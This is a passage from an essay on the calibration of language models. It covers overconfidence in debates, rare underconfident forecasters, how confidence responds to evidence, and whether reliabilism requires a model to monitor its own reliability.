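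Researchers may have no answer key when they ask a model how confident it is in a debate or a forecast. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates between models and privately asked each side for its chance of winning. Models on both sides tended to expect to win. If both sides say 70%, their chances add up to 140% instead of 100%, so they must be overconfident by 20 points on average, whoever wins.

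Newer models may be underconfident when they forecast. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 and other forecasting agents were too cautious, and suggests that training against overconfidence may be partly responsible. Schwarz calls these cases rare, so they don't show that current forecasters are usually too cautious, but they make it risky to adjust every model's confidence downwards.

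### What good calibration supports

If a model's confidence is well calibrated and higher for right answers, the model must contain some information about its own reliability. It may still have no reasons for any particular answer. For example, a model could state 95% confidence for every question about capital cities and 30% for every question about minor battles, because it is usually right about capitals and usually wrong about battles. Its confidence could be perfectly calibrated and distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well, even if the model had nothing to support its answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

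Good calibration doesn't show that a model would respond properly to new evidence either. For example, after the researchers rescaled Gemma 3's probabilities, its calibration error on the latitude questions was 0.09 and its AUROC was 0.88, both good results. But when another model disagreed with it, Gemma 3 changed its confidence more than twice as much as it should have.

In other cases, a model's confidence can respond sensibly to evidence, which a calibration score for one fixed set of questions cannot show. Kadavath and colleagues asked their largest model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When they added an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the prediction rose to 78%, although they had trained it only on questions without articles. Hints for solving mathematics problems also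 raised its confidence, and misleading hints raised it less than good ones.

A model can also be calibrated and still mislead people. DeVilling imagines one that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but writes "The answer is X" every time. A reader who believes every answer will be wrong about 15 of them. DeVilling proposes making the wording match the confidence, which would help readers but wouldn't give the model better reasons for its answers.

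A reliabilist can reply that these requirements are too strict. If knowledge is true belief from a reliable process, a model doesn't need reasons it can cite, but it may need to monitor itself. The quiz model that is right 60% of the time is not a reliable source if it answers every question. If it answers only when its confidence is 90%, it gives 50 answers and 45 are right. Withholding doubtful answers makes the process much more reliable, so on this view the ability to recognise them is part of what makes the remaining answers knowledge.

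This also helps us decide which process to assess. We could assess the answers that the model rates as likely to be right, rather than dividing its answers by subject, which reliabilism gives no rule for doing. But if Albert really knew when Queen Elizabeth died, even though he thought he was guessing, then self-monitoring can't be necessary for all knowledge. It seems necessary only when a model's unfiltered answers aren't reliable enough.

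How much the filter helps depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it withholds 20% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. That difference is within the range Kumaran found. Out of 100 questions, the model would give 40 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so the accuracy of the answers it gives would rise only from 50% to 57%. A reliabilist would have little reason to say it knew those answers.
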